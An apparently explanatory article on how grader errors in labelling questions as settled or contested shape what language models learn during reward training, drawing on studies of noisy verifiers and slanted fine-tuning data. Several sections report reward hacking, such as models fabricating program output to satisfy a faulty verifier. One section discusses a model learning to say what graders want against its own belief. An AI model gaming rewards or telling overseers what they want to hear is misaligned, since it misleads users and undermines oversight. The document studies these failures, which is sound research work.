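# How mislabelling settled and contested questions in reward training changes what a language model learns

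## Settled and contested questions, and how a label becomes a reward

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later, people or other AI models score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like those that scored well more likely.

These scores depend partly on how firmly a model answers. Under the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model should say no when asked whether the Earth is flat. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. Before anyone can score an answer, someone has to decide whether the question is settled or contested. If that decision is wrong, the resulting score affects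 training as strongly as a correct one would, and the model may carry the mistake into answers on other subjects.

### What makes a question settled

A question is settled if the evidence available at a given date supports one answer strongly enough to state it plainly. Whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is settled, because very large studies have looked for a link and found none. A question is contested if informed people still disagree for good reasons, about the evidence or about values. Settled questions suit a direct answer, which states one conclusion, while contested questions suit a balanced answer, which presents several positions as open.

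Disputes about evidence and disputes about values need separate treatment. Whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment is a contested empirical question. Economists have studied it for decades with good data and still reach different estimates, but better data could in principle settle it. Euthanasia is a dispute about values, because two people can agree on every fact about it and still weigh a patient's autonomy against the protection of the vulnerable differently. Many ordinary questions mix the two. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" involves both the effect on jobs and how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. Some questions about values are settled. For example, OpenAI wants its models to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

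Whether a question is settled also depends on the date. Until the 1980s most doctors held that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Then Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported a bacterium in the stomachs of ulcer patients. Doctors argued about it for roughly a decade, and by the mid-1990s they accepted that the bacterium caused most ulcers. A grader going by medical opinion would have called the question settled in 1980, contested in 1988 and settled again in 1996, with a different answer. A model learns from the labels assigned when it was trained, and these can go out of date while the model is still in use.

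There are three main tests of whether a question is settled or contested. The evidence test counts a question as settled when the available evidence makes one answer far more likely than any other. The expert-agreement test counts it as settled when nearly everyone qualified to judge gives the same answer. The reasonable-disagreement test counts it as contested when well-informed people arguing in good faith can hold opposing answers without making a reasoning error.

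People disagree about which of these tests to use. The first requires someone to weigh the evidence, and few graders can do that in every subject. Expert agreement is easier to look up, but it depends on who counts as an expert, and experts agreed on the wrong answer about ulcers for years. Reasonable disagreement works best for questions of value, but people can still disagree about what counts as reasonable. Philosophers of education have had a similar argument about which issues teachers should present as open.

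### From a written rule to a trained model

For the vaccine question, training begins with a written rule, such as "on factual questions, favour the answer with the strongest scientific support". These rules rarely list individual questions, so the grader, the person or AI judge who scores answers, has to decide how the rule applies. In doing so, the grader gives the question a status label, settled or contested. The label need not be written down, because a grader who prefers a plain "no" to a summary of differing opinions has already labelled the question settled.

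Developers often ask graders to choose between two answers instead of scoring each out of ten, because people tend to find choosing easier. Suppose answer A states that the vaccine does not cause autism and summarises the studies. Answer B reports that some parents see a link and health agencies do not, and leaves readers to make up their own minds. If the grader picks A, the training data will contain the question, both answers and the choice, but usually not the reason for it.

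A large collection of such choices trains the reward model, a second model whose job is to predict the score an answer would get. It gives each answer a number, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a predicted choice:

P(grader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A is one point ahead, it predicts that graders will choose A 73% of the time, and if A is two points ahead, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If three in four graders choose the direct answer to the vaccine question, its score ends up about 1.1 points higher than the balanced answer's. The reward model can then score answers that no grader has seen, including answers to new questions.

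The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to a question, and the reward model scores each of them. An algorithm then makes the answers that scored above average a little more probable and the others a little less so, and the cycle repeats over a great many questions. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, so that training maximises

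expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how differently the two models assign probabilities to the same text, and β sets how heavily it counts. By the end the policy answers the vaccine question with a plain no. Had most graders picked answer B, the same procedure would have pushed it towards the survey of opinion.

Some of a written rule's meaning can be lost as the rule is turned into a reward. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people and compared their preferences with the rankings of an AI model that applied the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the AI ranker about 80% of the time on average, and that the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracies. Some of those disagreements were probably about tone or taste. But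 politics and pseudoscience are also subjects where one would expect people to disagree about whether a question is settled, so errors in labelling questions as settled or contested are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects.

Finished models also sometimes depart from the Spec. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance was 72% for the older GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, of which the rules on balance are a small part, so they are not an error rate for status labels.

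### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. On political questions, Claude should lean towards balanced information and generally avoid giving unsolicited opinions. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". This phrase makes agreement the test for both facts and values, but doesn't specify whose agreement counts. A grader who looks for consensus among scientists could label a question differently from one who looks for it among voters.

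Anthropic limits Claude's use of balance to avoid a clear answer. In the same passage, it asks for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics. Elsewhere it calls deliberately vague or noncommittal answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that conflicts with the positions of official bodies. Balance on controversial topics is only a default, and a business building a product on Claude can switch it off, for example to give students one-sided material for debate practice.

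OpenAI's October 2025 text gives different guidance for different types of question. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights. Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, OpenAI wants a plain answer without "false neutrality". For example, when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should answer "Yes, of course they should!" rather than call this a complex question with many perspectives.

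For topics with several significant views, OpenAI asks the model to give each one attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict. Where much of the public rejects evolution, for example, weighting by acceptance would give that rejection a large share of the answer, while weighting by evidence would give it almost none. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier version of the spec, includes the complaint that popular opinion seemed to decide both how much attention a view received and whether it counted as true. The proposed remedy is for the model to explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgements, so that it can be direct about the empirical part of a mixed question and balanced about the values.

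OpenAI has since revised the Spec more than once. The version of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is how settled questions often come up, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers may explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer that wish from what a person seems to want to hear, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

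In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a new example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on government agencies. The approved answer describes the decision and gives the readings of both supporters and critics, while the rejected one silently adopts the critics' view. Mowshowitz finds the new version of the spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The older example about tall people has the same weakness, because graders are unlikely to mislabel that question and need help with those that are hard to classify as settled or contested.

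Anthropic's character training shows the link between a written rule and the reward most clearly. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as reinforcement learning that rewards answers for coming closer to a set of written traits, and lists several that the company has used since early 2024. The traits are written in the first person, as if by the model. One has the model avoid strong partisan stances on issues it believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement, so the model itself decides which issues pass the reasonable-disagreement test.

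Under another trait, the model should offer information or perspectives but withhold personal opinions on topics such as abortion rights, gun control measures, political parties, immigration policies and social justice. But a single topic can include both settled and contested questions. Whether abortion should be legal is contested, but whether it raises the risk of breast cancer is an empirical question, and large studies that followed women over time found no such effect. Read strictly, the trait allows the model to say so, since a fact is not a personal opinion. A grader who reads it loosely could still reward an answer that treats the cancer claim as open.

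Another trait, that nobody should be able to tell from the model's answers whether it is conservative or liberal, may add to the pressure. When one party disputes a well-supported finding, just stating the finding can sound partisan. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits. It checks the outcome by sending its models matched requests from opposing political sides, and it aims to keep all its training consistent with the constitution, including the requirement to be factually accurate. The published wording shows how a label error could arise, but not how often graders make one.

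### The two errors and their suspected effects

A grader can get the status of a question wrong in two directions.

| | Grader treats it as settled | Grader treats it as contested |
|---|---|---|
| **The question is settled** | Correct label: the reward favours a direct answer | False-contested label: the reward favours false balance |
| **The question is contested** | False-settled label: the reward favours manufactured consensus | Correct label: the reward favours a balanced answer |

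False balance means presenting a discredited answer as one that might still be right, as answer B did with vaccines and autism. Manufactured consensus means presenting one side of an unresolved dispute as the agreed view. A model would do this if it told users flatly that minimum-wage rises destroy jobs, or that they do not.

Errors of either type can be random or patterned. A tired grader who occasionally misreads a question makes random errors, which are unrelated to any recognisable feature of the question. A grader who treats everything about abortion as contested makes patterned errors, which the model can learn because they follow a feature it can detect.

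Mislabelling could plausibly affect the finished model in four ways. The most obvious is over-hedging, in which the model adds qualifications or opposing views that the evidence does not warrant. False-contested labels reward this directly. False-settled labels may teach the model to dismiss minority positions that have serious support. Either error could also damage calibration, the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If graders decide whether a question is settled by looking up what an official body has announced, the model may learn to defer to institutions and treat their announcements as a substitute for the evidence behind them.

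Nobody appears to have published an experiment that flips only the status label, trains a model on the result and measures what changes, so the evidence for all four effects is indirect and comes from experiments that altered something similar.

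## What the reward teaches when labels are wrong

The policy learns only from the scores its answers receive and has no access to a question's true status as settled or contested. A labelling error changes the model's behaviour if graders make it often enough on questions that look alike to the model, and simple algebra gives the threshold.

### When a balanced answer pays better

Let a be the share of settled questions that graders label contested, and b the share of contested questions they label settled. Let q be the chance that a question is contested, given what the model can see. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 when its form matches the label and 0 otherwise. Real graders also care about accuracy and clarity, but form decides between answers that are equally accurate and clear.

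A question can end up with a contested label in two ways. Either it is contested and the graders got it right, which has probability q(1 − b), or it is settled and they got it wrong, which has probability (1 − q)a. On average, then, a balanced answer earns

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

and a direct answer earns 1 minus that amount. Balancing pays better when the sum is above 1/2. As long as a + b is less than 1, this means

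q > (1/2 − a) / (1 − a − b)

| Settled questions labelled contested (a) | Contested questions labelled settled (b) | Balancing pays when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.69 |

When the labels are correct, the model gets the most reward by giving a balanced answer whenever the probability that a question is contested is above 0.5. (This treats balancing a settled question and taking a side on a contested one as equally harmful, which they may not be.) Equal error rates leave the threshold at 0.5, even at 30% in each direction, but they shrink the difference in reward between the two kinds of answer. Unequal rates move the threshold. If 30% of settled questions are labelled contested (a = 0.3) and 5% of contested questions are labelled settled (b = 0.05), it falls to 0.2/0.65, or 0.31. If the rates are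 swapped, it rises to 0.45/0.65, or 0.69.

Suppose a model is asked about the safety of a food additive, and 40% of the questions that look like this one to the model are contested. If graders make no mistakes, a direct answer has the higher expected reward. But if they label 30% of settled questions as contested (a = 0.3) and 5% of contested questions as settled (b = 0.05), a balanced answer has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.56, compared with 0.44 for a direct one. Training then pushes the model towards balanced answers on all such questions, even though most of them are settled.

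Error rates of this size matter less when a question's status is obvious. If the model can reliably classify a question as settled, q is close to 0, and with a = 0.3 a direct answer still earns 0.7, against 0.3 for a balanced one. Moderate errors therefore change the best answer first on questions whose status is hard for the model to classify. Once a passes 1/2, the threshold drops below zero and a balanced answer scores higher on every question, however clear the evidence. If b passes 1/2, a direct answer scores higher on every question.

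### How a low average hides a reversed reward

Both a and b can vary greatly by subject. Suppose a training set contains 850 settled questions, and graders mislabel 30 of them as contested. Most developers would probably accept this 3.5% error rate. If the errors fall at random, the model cannot distinguish the mislabelled questions from the rest, and a direct answer earns an average reward of 0.965.

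Now suppose that all 30 errors fall among 50 questions on politically charged subjects. Within that group a is 0.6, so a balanced answer earns 0.6 on average and a direct one 0.4. A model that can recognise the group earns most by balancing on all 50 questions, including the 20 that the graders labelled correctly. Its total reward then rises from 820 to 830, which would look like an improvement to a developer who watched only the reward, but the number of settled questions that get the right form of answer falls from 850 to 800.

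Errors are more likely to follow patterns like these than to be spread evenly, since people's disagreements with OpenAI's AI ranker clustered around subjects such as politics and pseudoscience.

### The pull of the starting model

The penalty for straying from the starting model changes these results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the standard formula for the policy that makes the best trade-off between reward and penalty:

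new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

On a settled question, a direct answer earns 1 − a on average and a balanced answer earns a. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a balanced answer by e^((2a − 1)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, as before.

If the starting model gives direct and balanced answers equally often and β is 0.25, training with no labelling errors produces a model that gives balanced answers to 1.8% of settled questions. This rises to 17% when a = 0.3 and 69% when a = 0.6.

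Without a penalty, an error rate of 0.3 would do no lasting harm on questions the model recognises as settled, because direct answers would still earn more reward and training would keep favouring them. With the penalty, the errors leave the model giving balanced answers to about one settled question in six. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 lowers that share to 1.8%, but it also raises the share at a = 0.6 from 69% to 88%. A weaker penalty therefore helps where graders are mostly right and does harm where they are mostly wrong, and a developer who sets one value for all subjects gets both effects.

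The result also depends on how the starting model behaves. If it already gives balanced answers to 80% of settled questions, then at β = 0.25 and a = 0.3 it ends up doing so for 45% of them, instead of 17%.

### What a reward model keeps

A reward model fits one set of scores to many choices, so isolated mistakes tend to cancel out, but a small preference that many graders share can remain in the scores.

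Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through such a case. Graders are evenly split between two answers, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score. Then a fifth of the comparisons come from graders who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of the answers. Its overall share of the choices rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and to fit this, the reward model has to score it higher by

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

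The policy can then turn a three-point shift among the graders into a twelve-point shift in the model. By the formula above, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/β). At β = 0.25 that is a factor of about 1.6, which raises its probability from 50% to 62%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that graders who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, the numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do related but different work. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the cause, and it would apply equally to graders who share a feeling that some subjects are too sensitive for a plain answer.

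Collecting more labels from the same graders would not remove a shared preference, because averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. The preference may also be hard to detect. In another of their examples, 1,000 graders work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. These graders provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones. The correlation leaves the average shift unchanged but makes it much harder to measure. Checking whether graders agree would not reveal the shift either, because people with the same bias agree with one another.

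A reward model can also pick up a preference that nobody meant to put into the data. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four datasets, covering encyclopedia facts, school science, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually larger in bigger models.

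Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, but this was rare, at about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed what they found. The second was style, such as false statements using "not" more often. To test this, they trained a very simple model that could learn only from short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the everyday facts but no clear relationship on the other three sets, and they did not settle on a cause.

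The political lean varied by topic. Among the models trained on truthfulness, it was strongest on labour unions and reversed on the death penalty and taxation. A preference for better-supported claims is a weak explanation for the lean on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The models were small by today's standards, another language model had written the political statements, and nobody trained a policy on the rewards. Even so, correct labels on settled questions did not produce a reward model that treated the two sides of contested questions alike.

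### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on how errors affect the policy comes from mathematics and programming, where a program called a verifier can check each answer against an answer key or a set of tests. Researchers can corrupt the verifier's scores by a known amount, train on the corrupted scores and measure the result with the original verifier. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors in October. They conclude that an error's structure, above all whether the policy can learn to exploit it, matters more than its rate.

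A verifier can reward a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed how the two combine when errors are random. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns it with probability equal to the false-positive rate. Common training algorithms compare several answers to the same question, so only the difference between these probabilities affects the direction of learning:

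J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The policy moves towards right answers if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and moves towards wrong answers if J is negative. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

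| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

At J = 0 the model learned almost nothing, and at J = −0.1 it lost nearly all its ability. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. In theory, any positive J should eventually lead to the same final performance, with errors only slowing training down, but the runs were too short to confirm this. The theory also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Rad and colleagues added such a penalty to their equations, the end point depended on J, as it does in the example with 17% balanced answers.

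When a grader wrongly labels a settled question contested, the direct answer loses its reward and the balanced answer gains one. Both error rates on settled questions therefore equal a, so J is 1 − 2a. On contested questions, J is 1 − 2b. In the example with 850 questions, J is 0.93 over the whole set but −0.2 within the group of 50 politically charged questions. By the rule that Rad and colleagues derived, training would improve the model's answers to most settled questions but make its answers to those 50 worse.

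In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of error. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for randomly chosen problems, so that wrong answers to those problems earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of problems flipped, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. The tolerance depended on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of problems were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

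Newer experiments on code gave similar but more tentative results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. They randomly selected problems and reversed the test results for all of the model's answers to them. At error rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within about one percentage point of the score from training without errors. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The test set had only 90 problems and each setting had only a few runs, so the true losses at 30% and below could be larger.

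Their algebra shows why the model can recover. Reversing every score for a problem also reverses the direction in which training pushes the policy. If this happens with probability p, the average push is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it is weaker but still in the right direction when p is below a half. A verifier that rejects every answer to a problem does less harm, because the answers all get the same score and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. Mislabelling a question as settled or contested acts like a reversal, pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

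Plesner and colleagues resampled the errors each time a problem came up in training, so a problem whose scores were reversed on one pass would usually be scored correctly on the next. But a grader who believes that the link between vaccines and autism is an open question will make the same mistake every time. The policy then gets no correct signal on that question, and can learn the right form of answer only from similar questions, if the grader labels those correctly.

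Random errors also reduce accuracy more under some training conditions. In experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, randomly flipping labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those experiments also lacked a common safeguard that limits the size of each update, and a short test suggested that restoring it would have recovered about six points.

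### Errors that follow a pattern

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips are a poor model of real mistakes, because practical verifiers usually apply fixed rules and whether the answer key is wrong depends on the question. In a more realistic experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key that included wrong answers the model itself had produced. When 10% of the key was wrong, average accuracy across the tests was 1.5 points lower than with a correct key, and when all of it was wrong, accuracy was 9.8 points lower.

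The model trained with an entirely wrong answer key did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Yet its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct key, because the rewarded answers were mistakes it already tended to make. Something similar could happen with status labels if an AI grader and the policy come from the same family of models and tend to classify the same subjects as controversial. The grader's errors would then fall on questions where the policy already hedges, and training would reinforce the hedging.

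Human errors did comparable damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models had 5–12% lower accuracy when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Many of the annotators' mistakes were due to ambiguous questions, and ambiguity probably also causes errors about whether a question is settled.

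Failures are most severe when a policy can produce whatever triggers the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums with three to six decimal numbers, using verifiers with specific faults built in. One faulty verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but its progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model began to write what looked like a program, invented its output and gave that as the answer. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

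To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues looked at how often a trigger appears in the model's answers before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. A common trigger tends to hold progress back if it goes with good answers, but leads to collapse if it goes with bad ones, because each reward then strengthens the behaviour that produces them. Rare triggers that go with bad answers usually disappear before they matter.

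A balanced answer to a settled question has both properties that led to collapse. Chatbots readily write balanced answers on almost any subject, and these are wrong by definition when the question is settled. If graders consistently reward such answers within a topic, the policy should learn to give them throughout it. The damage would probably be narrower than in the arithmetic runs, because the policy controls the form of its answer but not the question, and graders would still reward direct answers on correctly labelled subjects.

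Faults that only rejected right answers did much less harm. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector failed. Both models then improved at arithmetic. A policy can get around such a fault by finding another acceptable way to give the right answer. A false-contested label is harder to get around because the grader penalizes directness itself. The policy might still compromise, for example by surrounding a clear conclusion with opposing views, which would satisfy some graders but still be over-hedging.

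They also had the verifier accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct sum, on either side. They then removed half of that range, so that it accepted errors on one side only. The second verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced a worse model, apparently because all its mistakes pushed the model in the same direction. The same problem can arise with status labels. When a = b = 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, but reducing only b to 0.05 moves it to 0.31. Fixing only one kind of error makes the labels more accurate overall but can still make the model more biased on questions whose status it finds hard to judge.

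### How far these results apply to status labels

Results from mathematics may understate the harm that reward errors would do with status labels. Lv and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding only phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and it briefly reached 70.21% on MATH-500. They concluded that the model already knew how to solve most of the problems, and that training mainly brought out useful habits of reasoning. If so, wrong rewards did little harm because the model didn't rely on rewards to learn which answers were right. But a model does have to rely on them to learn a developer's policy on when to be direct, so errors would probably do more harm there.

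The choice of model is a further problem. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a version of Qwen, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can improve under rewards that carry no information. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a contributor to one such experiment reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.8 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 21.2 from rewards for incorrect answers, against 24.6 from correct rewards. Zhu and Kang later rechecked the "incorrect" answers and found that at least 16% were right.

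Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. The 40% figure for flipped problems comes from a related Qwen model on the same test, so it is a poor guide to how many wrong labels another model could tolerate. This doubt applies less to the damage from patterned errors, because Egashira and colleagues trained models on newly generated sums and found the same kinds of failure in OLMo.

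In an experiment closer to ordinary chatbot training, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests for help, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers to 200 requests. Training with the 85% reward model gave a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the 75% one, but about 25 points over the 65% one. The less accurate reward models also gave scores that were closer together, which itself weakens the training signal, so the drop can't be attributed to errors alone.

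In two runs, Plesner and colleagues rewarded the policy using AI judges instead of programming tests. With the larger judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in more than accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

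Status labels are probably most like rubrics, the written criteria that some developers give to AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas omitting some of them did only gradual harm. A false-contested label similarly reverses a criterion, but only for the questions it affects. In another experiment, researchers gave AI judges eight artificial biases to see whether a policy would find them. The policy learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to learn those less related to the task. A preference for balance on sensitive subjects is closely related to the task of answering questions about them, which suggests that a policy would find it early.

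## Why errors on some questions change answers to others

Suppose graders reward balanced answers to a few hundred settled questions about vaccines and climate change. At least four lessons fit those examples equally well, and they lead to different answers to the millions of other questions the finished model will face.

### Four lessons from the same examples

The model could change its belief about the topic, where "belief" means only the answer it ranks as most probable. If it came to rate a link between vaccines and autism as likely as not, it would also hedge on related questions, such as whether vaccines overload a baby's immune system, but it would have no reason to hedge on unrelated topics such as evolution.

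A model could learn a surface rule, such as "balance whatever sounds political", especially when the labelling errors follow a pattern. It would then apply the rule to evolution as well as vaccines, but might not apply it to a question about the same vaccine in the dry wording of a biology exam.

The examples could also change the model's persona, meaning its consistent pattern of behaviour. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer from its original training text, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. Rewards for false balance might shift the default towards a timid assistant that avoids taking a position on anything. False-settled labels might shift it towards an orthodox assistant that presents the majority view as the only one.

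The model could instead learn to say what graders want even when it believes otherwise. It would write that the evidence on vaccines is mixed, yet pick "no link" in a multiple-choice test. This habit could appear on any subject where graders' preferences are predictable, and it might extend to other kinds of dishonesty.

| Lesson from the false-contested labels | Do vaccines overload a baby's immune system? | Did humans evolve from earlier primates? | Does sound travel faster in water than in air? |
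|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief about vaccines and climate | Balanced | Direct | Direct |
| Surface rule about political-sounding questions | Balanced | Balanced | Direct |
| Timid character | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Saying what graders want | Balanced, but "no" in a multiple-choice test | Balanced if graders seem likely to want it | Direct, unless graders seem to want balance everywhere |

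A model can learn the same four lessons when a contested question is labelled as settled. If it is rewarded for stating flatly that minimum-wage rises destroy jobs, it could come to believe the claim, or it could start giving firm conclusions on any question that sounds like economics. It could also become an assistant that favours orthodox views in general, or continue to consider both positions plausible while asserting only one. A model can learn several of these lessons at once, and few experiments isolate one.

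### Small datasets with a slant

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of only 50 to 200 questions and answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers instead of earning rewards for its own. For the main experiment, they wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. The answers used dry academic prose, made only defensible claims and passed content moderation.

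Training on the right-leaning set moved the model's answers to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on the left-leaning set moved them to the left by a similar amount. Answers on everyday matters such as holiday planning and food shifted less. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. When asked open questions about various groups of people, the original model never expressed an extreme view, but the model trained on right-leaning economics did so in 28% of its answers.

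Putting five of the training examples into the prompt, without any training, reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects. Training therefore did more than bring out associations that a few examples in the prompt can trigger.

The balanced set is the nearest match to status labels, and training on it also shifted the model's answers on other subjects to the right of the original GPT-4.1's. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even balanced economics has right-leaning associations relative to the model's starting point. Chatbots usually start somewhat left of centre, so the training may have moved this one towards the middle. The experiment measured political lean, but not whether the model became more hesitant.

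Tone mattered as well as content. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, the shifts kept their direction but became weaker. Both versions made the same claims, so a changed belief about economics can't explain the difference. A surface rule or a changed character explains it better.

A second experiment separated tone from accuracy more sharply. Graham and colleagues wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety. One set was accurate and plain, another was accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination, and the third was pseudoscience. They then tested the original model and models trained on these answers with users who described dangerous delusions, such as one who was skipping insulin in the belief that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes. The original model scored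 0.74 for pushing back, the model trained on accurate answers in a wellness tone scored 0.58, and the one trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the model trained on the wellness tone offered sympathy.

The wellness-toned model also scored as more credulous on subjects from parenting to architecture. Part of that increase probably reflects the tone itself, because the score rose from 0.34 to 0.61 even on control questions. The plain, accurate answers lowered credulity in every category. If status labels work similarly, correct labels on settled questions would have benefits beyond their own subject, which would offset some of the harm from wrong labels.

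Some of the models seem to have taken on a character more than a position on a political scale. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with race science when a question presented it academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The model trained on pseudoscience accepted almost any challenge to mainstream opinion, whether from the left or the right. The model trained on a classical-music snob's opinions about music gave right-leaning answers about transgender people and left-leaning ones about the environment. These observations come from reading the models' answers rather than from a test of character, so they only suggest that the training changed it.

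### Political topics that move together

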